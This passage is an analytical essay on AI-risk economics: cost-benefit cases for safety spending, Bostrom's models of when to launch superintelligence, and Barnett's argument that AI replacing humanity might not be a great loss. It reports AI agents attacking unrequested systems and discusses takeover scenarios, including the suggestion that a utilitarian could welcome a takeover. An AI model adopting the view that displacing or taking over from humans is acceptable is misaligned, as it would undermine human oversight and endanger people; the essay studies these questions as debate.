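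The exact percentages are hard to accept. Jones says that removing all of the avoidable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the model seems to count ten years of spending in calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption in calculating the cost. If all ten years of cost are included and nothing else changes, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety at the baseline risk of 1%, so the best amount to spend is zero. At a 5% risk, the first dollar buys about $2.10 worth, and the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Large sums can still be justified after the correction, but only if the risk is higher than 1% or spending is more effective than Jones assumed. Jones did not present the results as exact, and told Gilson (2026),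 who writes for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't name the exact right number.

Jones also tests what happens if the typical person cares about future people. Adding one future generation, equal in size to the present population, raises the baseline answer from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The share of random runs with no spending falls from 33.1% to 15%. The cost problem affects these figures too, but concern for the future clearly increases the amount worth spending and makes some spending worthwhile in cases where self-interest alone would not.

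Jones assumes that early spending reduces risk much less than Shulman and Thornley's case requires. On Jones's baseline curve, the first $10 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 800,000, a twelfth of the cut that their AI spending needs to break even. The curve models safety spending on the scale of whole percentage points of GDP and includes no especially cheap opportunities at the start. Shulman and Thornley expect many such opportunities because, when they wrote, the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI.

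### The values that remain

The cost-benefit argument still contains value judgments. It values a life by what people will pay to avoid small risks, and richer people can pay more. American agencies raise the value they use as real incomes grow. By this standard, the same reduction in risk is worth less in a poor country than in a rich one. Many people would reject that as a claim about the worth of lives, even if they accept it as a way to decide how a nation spends its taxes.

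The calculation also counts only Americans. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people saves 5 million on average, of whom 181,500, or less than 4%, are American. Shulman and Thornley think there is a case for including foreigners, and they note that the Biden administration did so when it estimated the harm from carbon emissions. Including them would make the programme look better, so the conclusion does not depend on this judgment.

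Discounting also gives little weight to the distant future, even when nobody has decided to exclude it. American guidance justifies discounting partly by what the money could earn elsewhere and partly by people's preference for having good things sooner, which is a form of pure time discounting. A 7% rate roughly halves the value of a benefit ten years away and would reduce the value of a life a century away to less than an eight-hundredth.

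Two other assumptions are harder to remove. One is premise 6, that acts should be ranked by expected value, although the probabilities here are no smaller than those people act on when they buy a smoke alarm. The other is that death is bad because it takes away the life a person would otherwise have had. Lewis points out that people who reject this account of death may give the benefits less weight, but few of them are likely to object to road-safety rules, which the same reasoning supports.

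Someone who accepts ordinary public safety policy therefore already accepts nearly all the values in this case. The conclusion depends mostly on factual inputs, above all the size of the risk from AI and how much $10 billion can reduce it.

### Newer estimates of the risk

The AI estimates that Shulman and Thornley use date from 2020 to 2022. A later survey by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), which Jones cites, covered more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the means were above 10%. These figures are close to the older ones. The answers are opinions about a technology that did not yet exist, and Shulman and Thornley mention that researchers' answers in an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording.

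Some warnings from 2026 cover a much shorter period. A researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. That is about ten times the risk per decade that Ord's estimate implies. A month earlier, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk that its own models would behave in uncontrolled ways from "very low" to "low". Neither is as good as a forecast with a track record, because the first is one person's judgment and the second is a company's rating of its own products, with no probability attached.

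The table gives the share of the decade's AI risk that $10 billion would have to remove, for different levels of that risk, assuming every AI catastrophe kills 5 billion people.

| AI risk over the decade | To pass Shulman and Thornley's test | To match bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 15% | Impossible |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 50% |
| 1% (close to Ord's estimate) | 0.15% | 5% |
| 10% (the departing researcher) | 0.015% | 0.5% |

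A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can still support spending on AI safety if it removes 1/65 of that risk. To do as much good as the same money spent on bednets, it would have to remove half the risk, which is hard to believe. If the risk is 10%, someone who cares only about people alive today has a serious case for putting AI safety first, provided the spending reduces the risk by more than a trivial amount.

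The timing of the risk also matters on the present-people view. In 2018, Lewis thought the danger would probably be greater later in the century, and counted this as a point against that view's case for preventing extinction. If most of the danger falls in the next few years, almost everyone it threatens is already alive.

### Overshooting

Shulman and Thornley see a political advantage in leaving future generations out of the calculation, because the case then does not call for extreme measures. A government that fully followed the longtermist argument might even build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley doubt that voters would accept this. They also see a moral objection to imposing a policy that most citizens reject, whether or not it could succeed.

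They think longtermists would lose little by settling for cost-benefit analysis, since it already justifies the best ways of reducing existential risk, and extra measures tend to overlap with these. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, adding the other would reduce it by only a quarter of a point.

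Even so, the remaining risk could still seem large to a longtermist. In the example, both measures together leave a risk of a quarter of a percentage point. If a third measure halved it again, then on Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of 100 trillion future lives, it would save 125 billion lives on average. A believer in the total view would pay almost anything for that. Shulman and Thornley's other reason to stop is better. They argue that longtermists owe some respect to their fellow citizens' preferences and will achieve more if people trust them not to go too far. They therefore want longtermists to commit to the compromise in private lobbying as well as in public.

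Citizens can still choose to pay for the distant future. Shulman and Thornley would add people's "altruistic willingness to pay" to the calculation, meaning what they would give to uphold their moral commitments. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could restart civilisation. Longtermists could increase this budget only by persuading people to pay more.

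Ord rejects the charge that longtermism goes too far. He argues that many moral views consider it especially bad for one generation to end humanity, and that they need not rely on the number of people who would otherwise have lived. Someone might feel bound by a partnership with the past 10,000 generations and not want to break it. According to the EA Forum's *ethics of existential risk*, his book *The Precipice* discusses five grounds for concern about existential risk: the future, the present, the past, the virtues of a civilisation and humanity's cosmic significance. A longtermist can give equal weight to people at all times and still accept limits on what the state may force people to give up for others, just as someone who gives equal weight to people in all countries can. Ord proposed raising world spending on existential risks from under a thousandth of a percent of world output to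 at least a hundred times as much, and perhaps eventually to 1%.

Shulman and Thornley reply that they are criticizing the best-known longtermist argument, which rests on the enormous number of good lives that may never exist. They agree that other longtermist arguments don't go too far, but object that these give a government no way to decide how much risk reduction would justify spending a billion dollars.

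Ord seems right that a longtermist can consistently stop short of extreme sacrifices. But a limit on sacrifice does not determine which programmes below the limit to fund, and cost-benefit analysis does. The two positions can also be combined. Loyalty to past generations is a moral commitment like any other, so the calculation can include what citizens who feel it would pay to ensure that humanity continues.

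### What public appeals say

Recent public appeals for caution mostly cite dangers to people who are alive now or soon will be. Anyone who believes the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has enough reason to oppose building superintelligent AI, even without considering future generations.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says two developments changed his mind: AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI, and in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also mentions cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption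 and the need for society to have a say. A voter who cares only about the next few decades could accept all of these reasons.

He describes the benefits in similar terms. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The harms and benefits he spells out do not depend on future generations, although he also speaks of "humanity", which can include them.

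The reasons people give in public are weak evidence of their private reasons. A longtermist who followed Shulman and Thornley's advice would appeal to voters' own safety and might write much the same essay. But the appeals do show that people can argue for large changes in AI policy without asking their audience to accept a view about future people.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because of what AI could do for medicine and poverty and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. In September he had suggested that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures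 Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the United States is not that far ahead of China, he thinks such a slowdown probably requires an international agreement, and he wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one.

They disagree here mainly about how hard the technical problem is and what governments can achieve, and someone who counts only the interests of people alive today could side with either. But the length of the delay matters a lot on that view. If it lasted a year or two, relatively few people might die whom better medicine could have saved. If it lasted several decades, many of the people it was supposed to protect would die before it ended. Bostrom discusses this trade-off in a 2026 paper.

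## The case that people alive today gain from speed

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much risk people alive today should accept from an AI that could prevent most of those deaths but could also kill everyone. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who may die in surgery but will die without it. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette that critics of rapid AI development often make, because people who refuse the gamble are not safe either.

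He calls his standpoint person-affecting, but he takes the narrowest version, the present-people view. He also leaves out considerations he calls "arcane", such as whether we live in a simulation and whether digital minds matter morally.

### Launch now or never

The simplest model offers two options: launch superintelligent AI today or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

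(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If AI adds only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the break-even risk falls to about 33%.

The general condition also allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by the rate, so m₁/m₀ is 40/1,400 in the first example. If life after AI is twice as good, the break-even risk rises from 97.1% to 98.6% in the first example and from 33% to 67% in the second.

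At the break-even point in the first example, people choose between 40 years for certain and a 1-in-35 chance of 1,400 years. Few would be indifferent between the two, and several of Bostrom's refinements address reasons why.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, 2.5% of people die each year before launch, and the risk from launching falls by a fixed proportion each year. Expected years of life are then

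years lived before launch + chance of living until launch × chance that launch succeeds × 1,400

This total is highest if people launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r is the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and it is best to launch when the risk reaches 18.6%. At that point, another year of work would lower the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. But about 2% of people would die during that year and miss the benefits of a successful launch, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

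The table gives the best delay for different starting risks, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | Never |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
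| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly falls, waiting achieves little.

Bostrom then adds three refinements. The next table shows how the best delay changes across four cases. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

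| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | At once | 14.3 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| With life twice as good after AI | At once | 6.7 years | At once | 27.1 years |
| With diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

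The break-even risk depends heavily on the rate of pure time discounting. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years of life are worth about 33 years today and 40 expected years are worth about 18, so the break-even risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting shrinks the value of the long future, which weakens the longtermist case for caution but usually strengthens the case on the present-people view, where a long future is what people gain by accepting the risk. Bostrom points out that the effect on present people can reverse if life after AI would be much better than life now, since impatient people then want the better life sooner.

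The better life after AI would be, the stronger the case for an earlier launch. But however good that life would be, people still have a reason to wait as long as safety work raises their chance of reaching it by more than the delay lowers it.

The last refinement accounts for most people valuing the next ten years of life more than ten years a millennium from now. Bostrom takes a typical curve from health economics, on which the value of a life is proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74. Someone with this curve would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and twice as much remaining life, but would accept one between immediate death and three times as much. The curve makes the model more cautious, though not by much. With an 80% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, people should still launch when there is a 58% chance that everyone dies.

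### A pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore separates the years before AGI exists from any deliberate pause between its arrival and its full deployment.

In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, 10% for five years and 2% after that. With all three refinements, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk of launching today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50% and 3 years if it is 80%. In the 50% case, the risk at launch is still about 15%.

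Bostrom also considers the case where people can choose how fast to reach AGI. With a 50% starting risk in the same scenario, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and then pause for about four years before launching it. It would still launch 11 months earlier than if it had taken the full five years to build and launched without a pause. This result depends on a burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects once AGI exists. Nobody has observed such a burst, and it might be smaller if developers raced to build AGI. But Bostrom thinks the date of AGI is hard to change, because it depends mostly on technical difficulty and competitive investment.

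The best length for a pause also depends on ordinary death rates. If they fell to the level of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI arrived, before it was fully deployed, the best pause in the 50% case would rise from 1.3 to 6.1 years. Bostrom thinks death rates are more likely to rise at that stage, because new treatments need long trials while nearly general AI could quickly spread the ability to make bioweapons. Doubling the death rate leaves the best pause at 1.3 years in the 50% case and shortens it from 3 years to 1.3 in the 80% case.

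In another version, nobody knows the risk at the start, but tests give some information about it. People then do best by launching early if a system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. In the same scenario, this policy lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

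### Who gains most from haste

The best launch date differs from person to person. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the basic timing formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should want to launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose and more to gain from launching.

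Bostrom argues that a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch. He says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. He gives no figures for how much earlier the launch should be.

Bostrom also considers the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. If this is right, AI has much less to offer, the young risk losing decades that the old have already had, and the best delay becomes significantly longer. He replies that extra years seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which advanced medicine and a richer world could change. Even now, he notes, many old people value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give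 up at most one month out of a year in exchange for excellent health.

### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down before they scale it up and deploy it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Lifland instead wants a pause as soon as possible.

But Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can simply pick a launch date, and attempts to delay one could backfire. A pause that comes too early might make people unwilling to accept a later one. Development might move to the military or to secret programmes. Hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. The pause might also never end. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this ends when a competitor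 catches up. He thinks the current leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead.

In the online discussion, he said that the present-people view is not the one he would accept all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight within a more complex view, which makes its implications worth working out. He had planned to include an analysis that also counted future generations, but left it out because the paper was already too long.

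### The same author in 2003

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom concluded that a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In the 2026 model, if the risk is about 10%, the same cut is worth a delay of five to six months, which is shorter by a factor of about 20 million. The cut adds 14 years to life expectancy (1% of 1,400), and each year of delay takes away about 30 years.

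Bostrom recognised in 2003 that the answer depends on who counts. The 2003 figure includes everyone who might ever live, while the 2026 model includes only people alive now.

Adding future people to the basic timing formula shows how much difference they make. Take a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, and Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of 100 trillion future lives, at 70 years each. Assume that a catastrophe would prevent all of these lives and a delay would prevent none.

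| Who counts | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People alive now, and future people at a thousandth of the weight | About 15 years | 11% |
| People alive now, and future people at full weight | About 90 years | 0.004% |

The conclusion about delay therefore depends heavily on whose interests count. Nearly everyone alive today would die during a 90-year delay, but if future people's interests have full weight, the benefits of the delay far outweigh those deaths.

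The last row also depends on the factual assumption that nothing else threatens humanity during the delay. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and a successful AI would remove them, the best delay falls from 90 years to about 38, and the risk at launch rises to about 1%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues more generally that delaying AI tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks combined, and tends to raise it otherwise. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) also weighs the danger of AI against the dangers it could remove, and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder adds that selfish actors should accept even more risk. He worries that giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because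 they may deploy AI sooner.

### If the prize is wealth

Besides long life, people alive today might gain from faster economic growth due to AI, which is the subject of Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*. As Bostrom summarises it, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best duration depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises, which economists call the curvature of utility.

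A simple example, separate from Jones's model, shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth three times that income, roughly what a $10 million value of a statistical life implies for an American with 40 years left. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, people should accept up to a 43% risk of death to become ten times richer and up to a 61% risk to become a hundred times richer. The acceptable risk approaches 100% as income grows without limit. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, the maximum acceptable risks fall to 23% and just under 25%, and no increase in income could justify a risk above 25%.

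Jones also finds that people should tolerate a much higher total risk if AI lowers death rates. When well-being is added up year by year, each additional year of life keeps adding to the total, while more wealth adds little for someone already rich. The case for speed on the present-people view therefore depends more on whether AI would greatly extend life than on whether it would make people rich.

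### What the critics dispute

Raising Bostrom's assumed lifespan of 1,400 years would make very little difference to his result. Some critics consider the figure arbitrary and say the result depends on it, and one suggests that a figure of a million years would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. But if the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 18.6%, and even an infinite lifespan raises that threshold only to 19.2%. A lower figure matters much more. If AI extends remaining life from 40 years to only 60, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%. The best delay then rises from 8 months to nearly 11 years for a 20% starting risk, and from 9.4 years to 19.5 for a 50% risk. The basic result therefore depends on whether AI would extend life a great deal, which is a question of fact.

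Another factual objection is that there may be safer ways to extend life. Critics complain that Bostrom models safety progress in detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine will defeat ageing in the next few decades. They also say he ignores cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom replied that progress in either field would lengthen the best delay, but that anti-ageing research has moved slowly and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early.

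The critics are right that expectations about anti-ageing medicine matter a great deal here. Bostrom says that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI 50 years from now, because most people alive today could expect to live that long. Someone who thinks such a breakthrough is likely could favour a long delay without giving any weight to future generations.

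The models also average over people. If a successful AI gave 1,400 years to a tenth of the population and nothing to anyone else, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 176, and the break-even risk would be 77%. Nine people in ten would face a high risk of death for no benefit. Whether the treatment would reach everyone is a factual question. If it would not, deciding whether huge gains for a few can make up for such a risk to everyone else is a question of values.

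A related objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in the model can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. One critic argues that almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, and that the first is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, since it probably leaves no survivors. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. These replies rely on values that the life-expectancy calculation leaves out. Including those values could change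 both the recommended delay and the simple break-even figure.

The models also treat death as the worst outcome, and critics object that AI could lead to something worse, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls it. Bostrom's conclusion instead stresses that a misaligned AI might spare many people, so the highest tolerable risk could be greater for misalignment than for extinction. Both possibilities are real, and counting only the chance that people are spared makes speed look better than it should.

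The most common complaint is that the model counts only the years of life of people alive today, although most of them also value the survival of their children and of humanity. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a longer delay but concern for ageing parents favours a shorter one, and he suggests in the paper that the two may roughly cancel out. On humanity's survival, he argued that governments act more as if they cared only about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever exist.

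That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because people can care about future generations less than about themselves and still care a lot. Suppose people in the earlier example, with a 50% starting risk, would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to improve humanity's chances of survival. They could then wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%. So a policy that served everything people alive today care about could be considerably more cautious than one that only tried to lengthen their lives. How much they would give up is a factual question about their values, and Bostrom's models do not address it.

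Finally, some critics expect people to quote the paper in support of speeding up AI while ignoring its assumptions. They complain that Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that it is appropriate only on the present-people view. He answered that the words "existing people" are in the subtitle, and that philosophers routinely work out what follows from views they do not fully accept. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a blog post announcing the paper, quotes the abstract, including the sentence that states the person-affecting stance. A reader who doesn't know the term "person-affecting" could still easily miss that this stance excludes everyone not yet born. The complaint is about how Bostrom presents the argument, so it would be just as reasonable if all his calculations were correct.

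## Whether replacement by AI would be a loss

In the earlier example, giving future people full weight made a 90-year delay the best choice. That result depended on the assumption that an AI catastrophe would prevent every future life, which Matthew Barnett disputes. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build a civilisation, but AI systems that killed or displaced humanity could build their own.

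His argument against the usual longtermist case for delay runs as follows:

1. Bostrom's case for putting safety ahead of speed works because an existential catastrophe destroys nearly all future value, while a delay costs very little of it.
2. An asteroid that ended all complex life would destroy that value.
3. AIs that replaced humans might instead spread through the universe and fill it with thinking beings.
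4. An impartial utilitarian counts the well-being of all sentient beings equally, whatever their species and whatever they are made of.
5. A takeover therefore destroys most future value only if the AI civilisation would be worth much less than the human one.
6. Advocates of delay rarely offer evidence for this, so their real motive seems to be a preference for the human species.

Barnett still regards human extinction as a disaster, because everyone alive would die. But he doesn't think it would be far worse than the same billions of people dying of old age over several decades, which is what they face now. In a longer essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he calls the view that it would be far worse "human species preservationism". Someone who holds this view would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years to cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, even though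 billions of people would die early as a result. Someone who cares only about people alive now would reject that delay.

The first five steps seem right. The sixth is Barnett's guess about other people's motives, based on his reading and conversations, and he says it does not describe every advocate of delay. He also accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay by supplying the missing premise. People who leave that premise out may just think it is obvious.

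### What an AI civilisation would have to be worth

Let v be the value of an AI civilisation as a fraction of the value of a human one. A takeover then costs the future

(1 − v) × value of the human future

Suppose a policy lowers by one percentage point the chance of a takeover that kills everyone. Suppose also that a human future would hold 10¹⁸ lives, which is Greaves and MacAskill's figure for an Earth with digital minds. The last column of the table adjusts Bostrom's claim that a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk is worth a delay of 10 million years.

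| Worth of an AI civilisation | Living people saved, on average | Future value saved, in lives | Delay worth accepting for the future's sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of a human one | 80 million | 10 quadrillion | 10 million years |
| 50% | 80 million | 5 quadrillion | 5 million years |
| 100% | 80 million | None | None |
| 150% | 80 million | A loss of 5 quadrillion | None |

If an AI civilisation would be worth 50% as much as a human one, preventing takeover does half as much for the future, but the practical advice hardly changes. Even at 99%, a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify a delay of 100,000 years. The lives of people alive now matter more than the difference between the two futures only if the AI civilisation's value is within about one part in 125 million of the human one's. At 100%, only the interests of people alive now are left to consider, and in Bostrom's 2026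 model the same cut in risk is worth months of delay.

Barnett's argument therefore works only if an AI civilisation would be worth about as much as a human one, or more. He suggests that work on alignment, which means giving AI systems the goals people want them to have, is "plausibly approximately neutral" for a total utilitarian. An exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence. If the expected value of an AI civilisation is slightly lower, a total utilitarian should accept enormous delays to prevent a takeover. If it is slightly higher, they should want the takeover to happen, and Barnett acknowledges that utilitarianism could imply this. Most people would not let humanity's survival depend on such an estimate, which supports his suspicion that they care about something besides total well-being, although what they care about need not be the species.

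An AI takeover could also be worse than an empty universe. An AI indifferent to suffering might create a vast workforce that felt pain, if pain made the workers more useful.

### Conscious machines

One could fill the gap in the case for delay by claiming that AIs will not be conscious, so nothing can go well or badly for them. Barnett doubts this, because consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet the last ancestor they shared with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He adds that leading theories explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, which a machine could imitate. Under the version of utilitarianism that counts satisfied preferences instead of pleasure, an AI might matter morally without being conscious.

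The octopus is weaker evidence than it looks, because octopuses and humans both have nervous systems that evolved to keep an animal alive, while engineers produce AI in quite different ways. Barnett thinks AIs that have to cope with the physical world may come under similar pressures, though this is a forecast.

Doubts about machine consciousness also apply to the future that humans would build, since most of the minds in it might be digital too. If no machine can be conscious, the only conscious lives a takeover could remove from the future are biological. If machines can be conscious, any difference in value between a human-built and an AI-built civilisation applies to a billion times as many lives, on Greaves and MacAskill's figures for the Milky Way. A total utilitarian who sees a 30% chance that machines can never be conscious should therefore base the decision almost entirely on the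 70% chance that they can.

Some machines may be capable of consciousness while others are not. Detailed copies of human brains might have experiences, for example, while efficient artificial workers have none. The value of each future would then depend on which kind its rulers chose to build. Barnett expects that choice to depend mostly on what is cheapest to produce, whoever is in charge. A commenter named Ryan, who works on preventing takeover and admits that this may bias him, replied that beings created in order to have good lives could hold far more value per unit of computing power than beings created to work. If so, the value of a future depends mostly on how many people or AIs would try to create such lives. Barnett answered that an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds just as much well-being as one that makes others happy. Ryan agreed that the motive doesn't affect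 the value of the happiness, but thought selfish AIs would create far fewer happy beings.

If AIs can have interests, those interests also matter before any takeover. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both losing control of them and mistreating them. Anyone who worries less about takeover because AI minds have worth must also ask whether today's methods of control would wrong those minds. The risk of mistreatment can also be a reason for delay, because people cannot mistreat minds they have not yet built.

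### Fragile value

Even conscious AIs might create a future that contains little of value. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that a future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He thinks human values have many parts, and that losing even one can eliminate almost all of a future's value.

He gives three examples. A mind that shared nearly all our values but never got bored might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feelings that come with discovery, love and friendship, without caring whether it had discovered anything or had any friends. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so there would be nobody to enjoy them.

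A utilitarian who counts only pleasure would see a clear loss only in the third example. The first is close to ideal on the total view, and it resembles the universe of copies that led MacAskill to look for an alternative to that view. Someone who finds all three futures bleak must value variety and real achievement as well as pleasure. Barnett's account leaves little room for this position. The position also differs from a preference for the human species, because a future run by humans could have the same faults.

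Yudkowsky expected people to accuse him of prejudice. He says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thinks the wish for such a galaxy is itself a human value, which most possible minds would not share, and that nobody will bring it about unless they want it.

Barnett replies that the AIs people build will not have random goals. Developers train them on huge amounts of human writing, so they will probably pick up human ideas about what is worth having, even if their preferences differ from ours. He also thinks a life with odd goals can still have value. A conscious machine might get satisfaction from making paperclips, just as a person can from owning a luxury watch.

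The point about training is good, and Yudkowsky wrote his essay long before such systems existed. Training makes a completely alien future less likely, but it does not rule out a near miss, which Yudkowsky thinks could still lose almost everything. How bad a near miss would be depends on which values training reliably passes on, and neither of them has much evidence about that.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, warned in 2018 against confusing the question of whether an AI can suffer or flourish with the question of whether it would be good if the AI got what it wanted. People might owe an AI decent treatment without wanting it to run the universe. Optimists tend to compare AIs to children, he wrote, but one could just as well compare them to corporations, such as an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of profit. He also worried that companies would design AIs to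 seem sympathetic, so that anyone who doubted their worth would look like a moral monster.

Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it. He said more thought could lower this to zero or raise it above 90%. At 25%, the one-point cut in the table would still be worth a delay of 7.5 million years.

Christiano did think some unaligned AIs would make good successors, meaning that he would rather give them control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, such a successor must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI. One candidate was a civilisation that evolved inside a computer simulation. If every civilisation tested its simulated aliens for kindness and then handed its world to the kind ones, the kind civilisations would in effect swap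 worlds and avoid the risk of extinction. Christiano called the idea insane and did not defend it, but included it to show that good unaligned successors might exist.

### Whether humans would do better

Another possible premise is that humans are more likely than AIs to promote what matters. Barnett says that nobody knows enough to claim this. He argues that an AI civilisation could turn out much better or much worse than a human one, so ignorance gives no more reason to delay AI than to speed it up.

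A commenter named Rohin answered this symmetry argument with a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold 1,000 of them, each with equal influence. We know some people are utilitarians, so utilitarianism is one of the 1,000 and gets 1/1,000 of the influence in a human future. Suppose AIs instead hold S of the million, drawn at random. The chance that utilitarianism is among them is S in a million, and if it is, it gets 1/S of the influence. Its expected share is therefore one in a million whatever S is, a thousandth of its share under human control.

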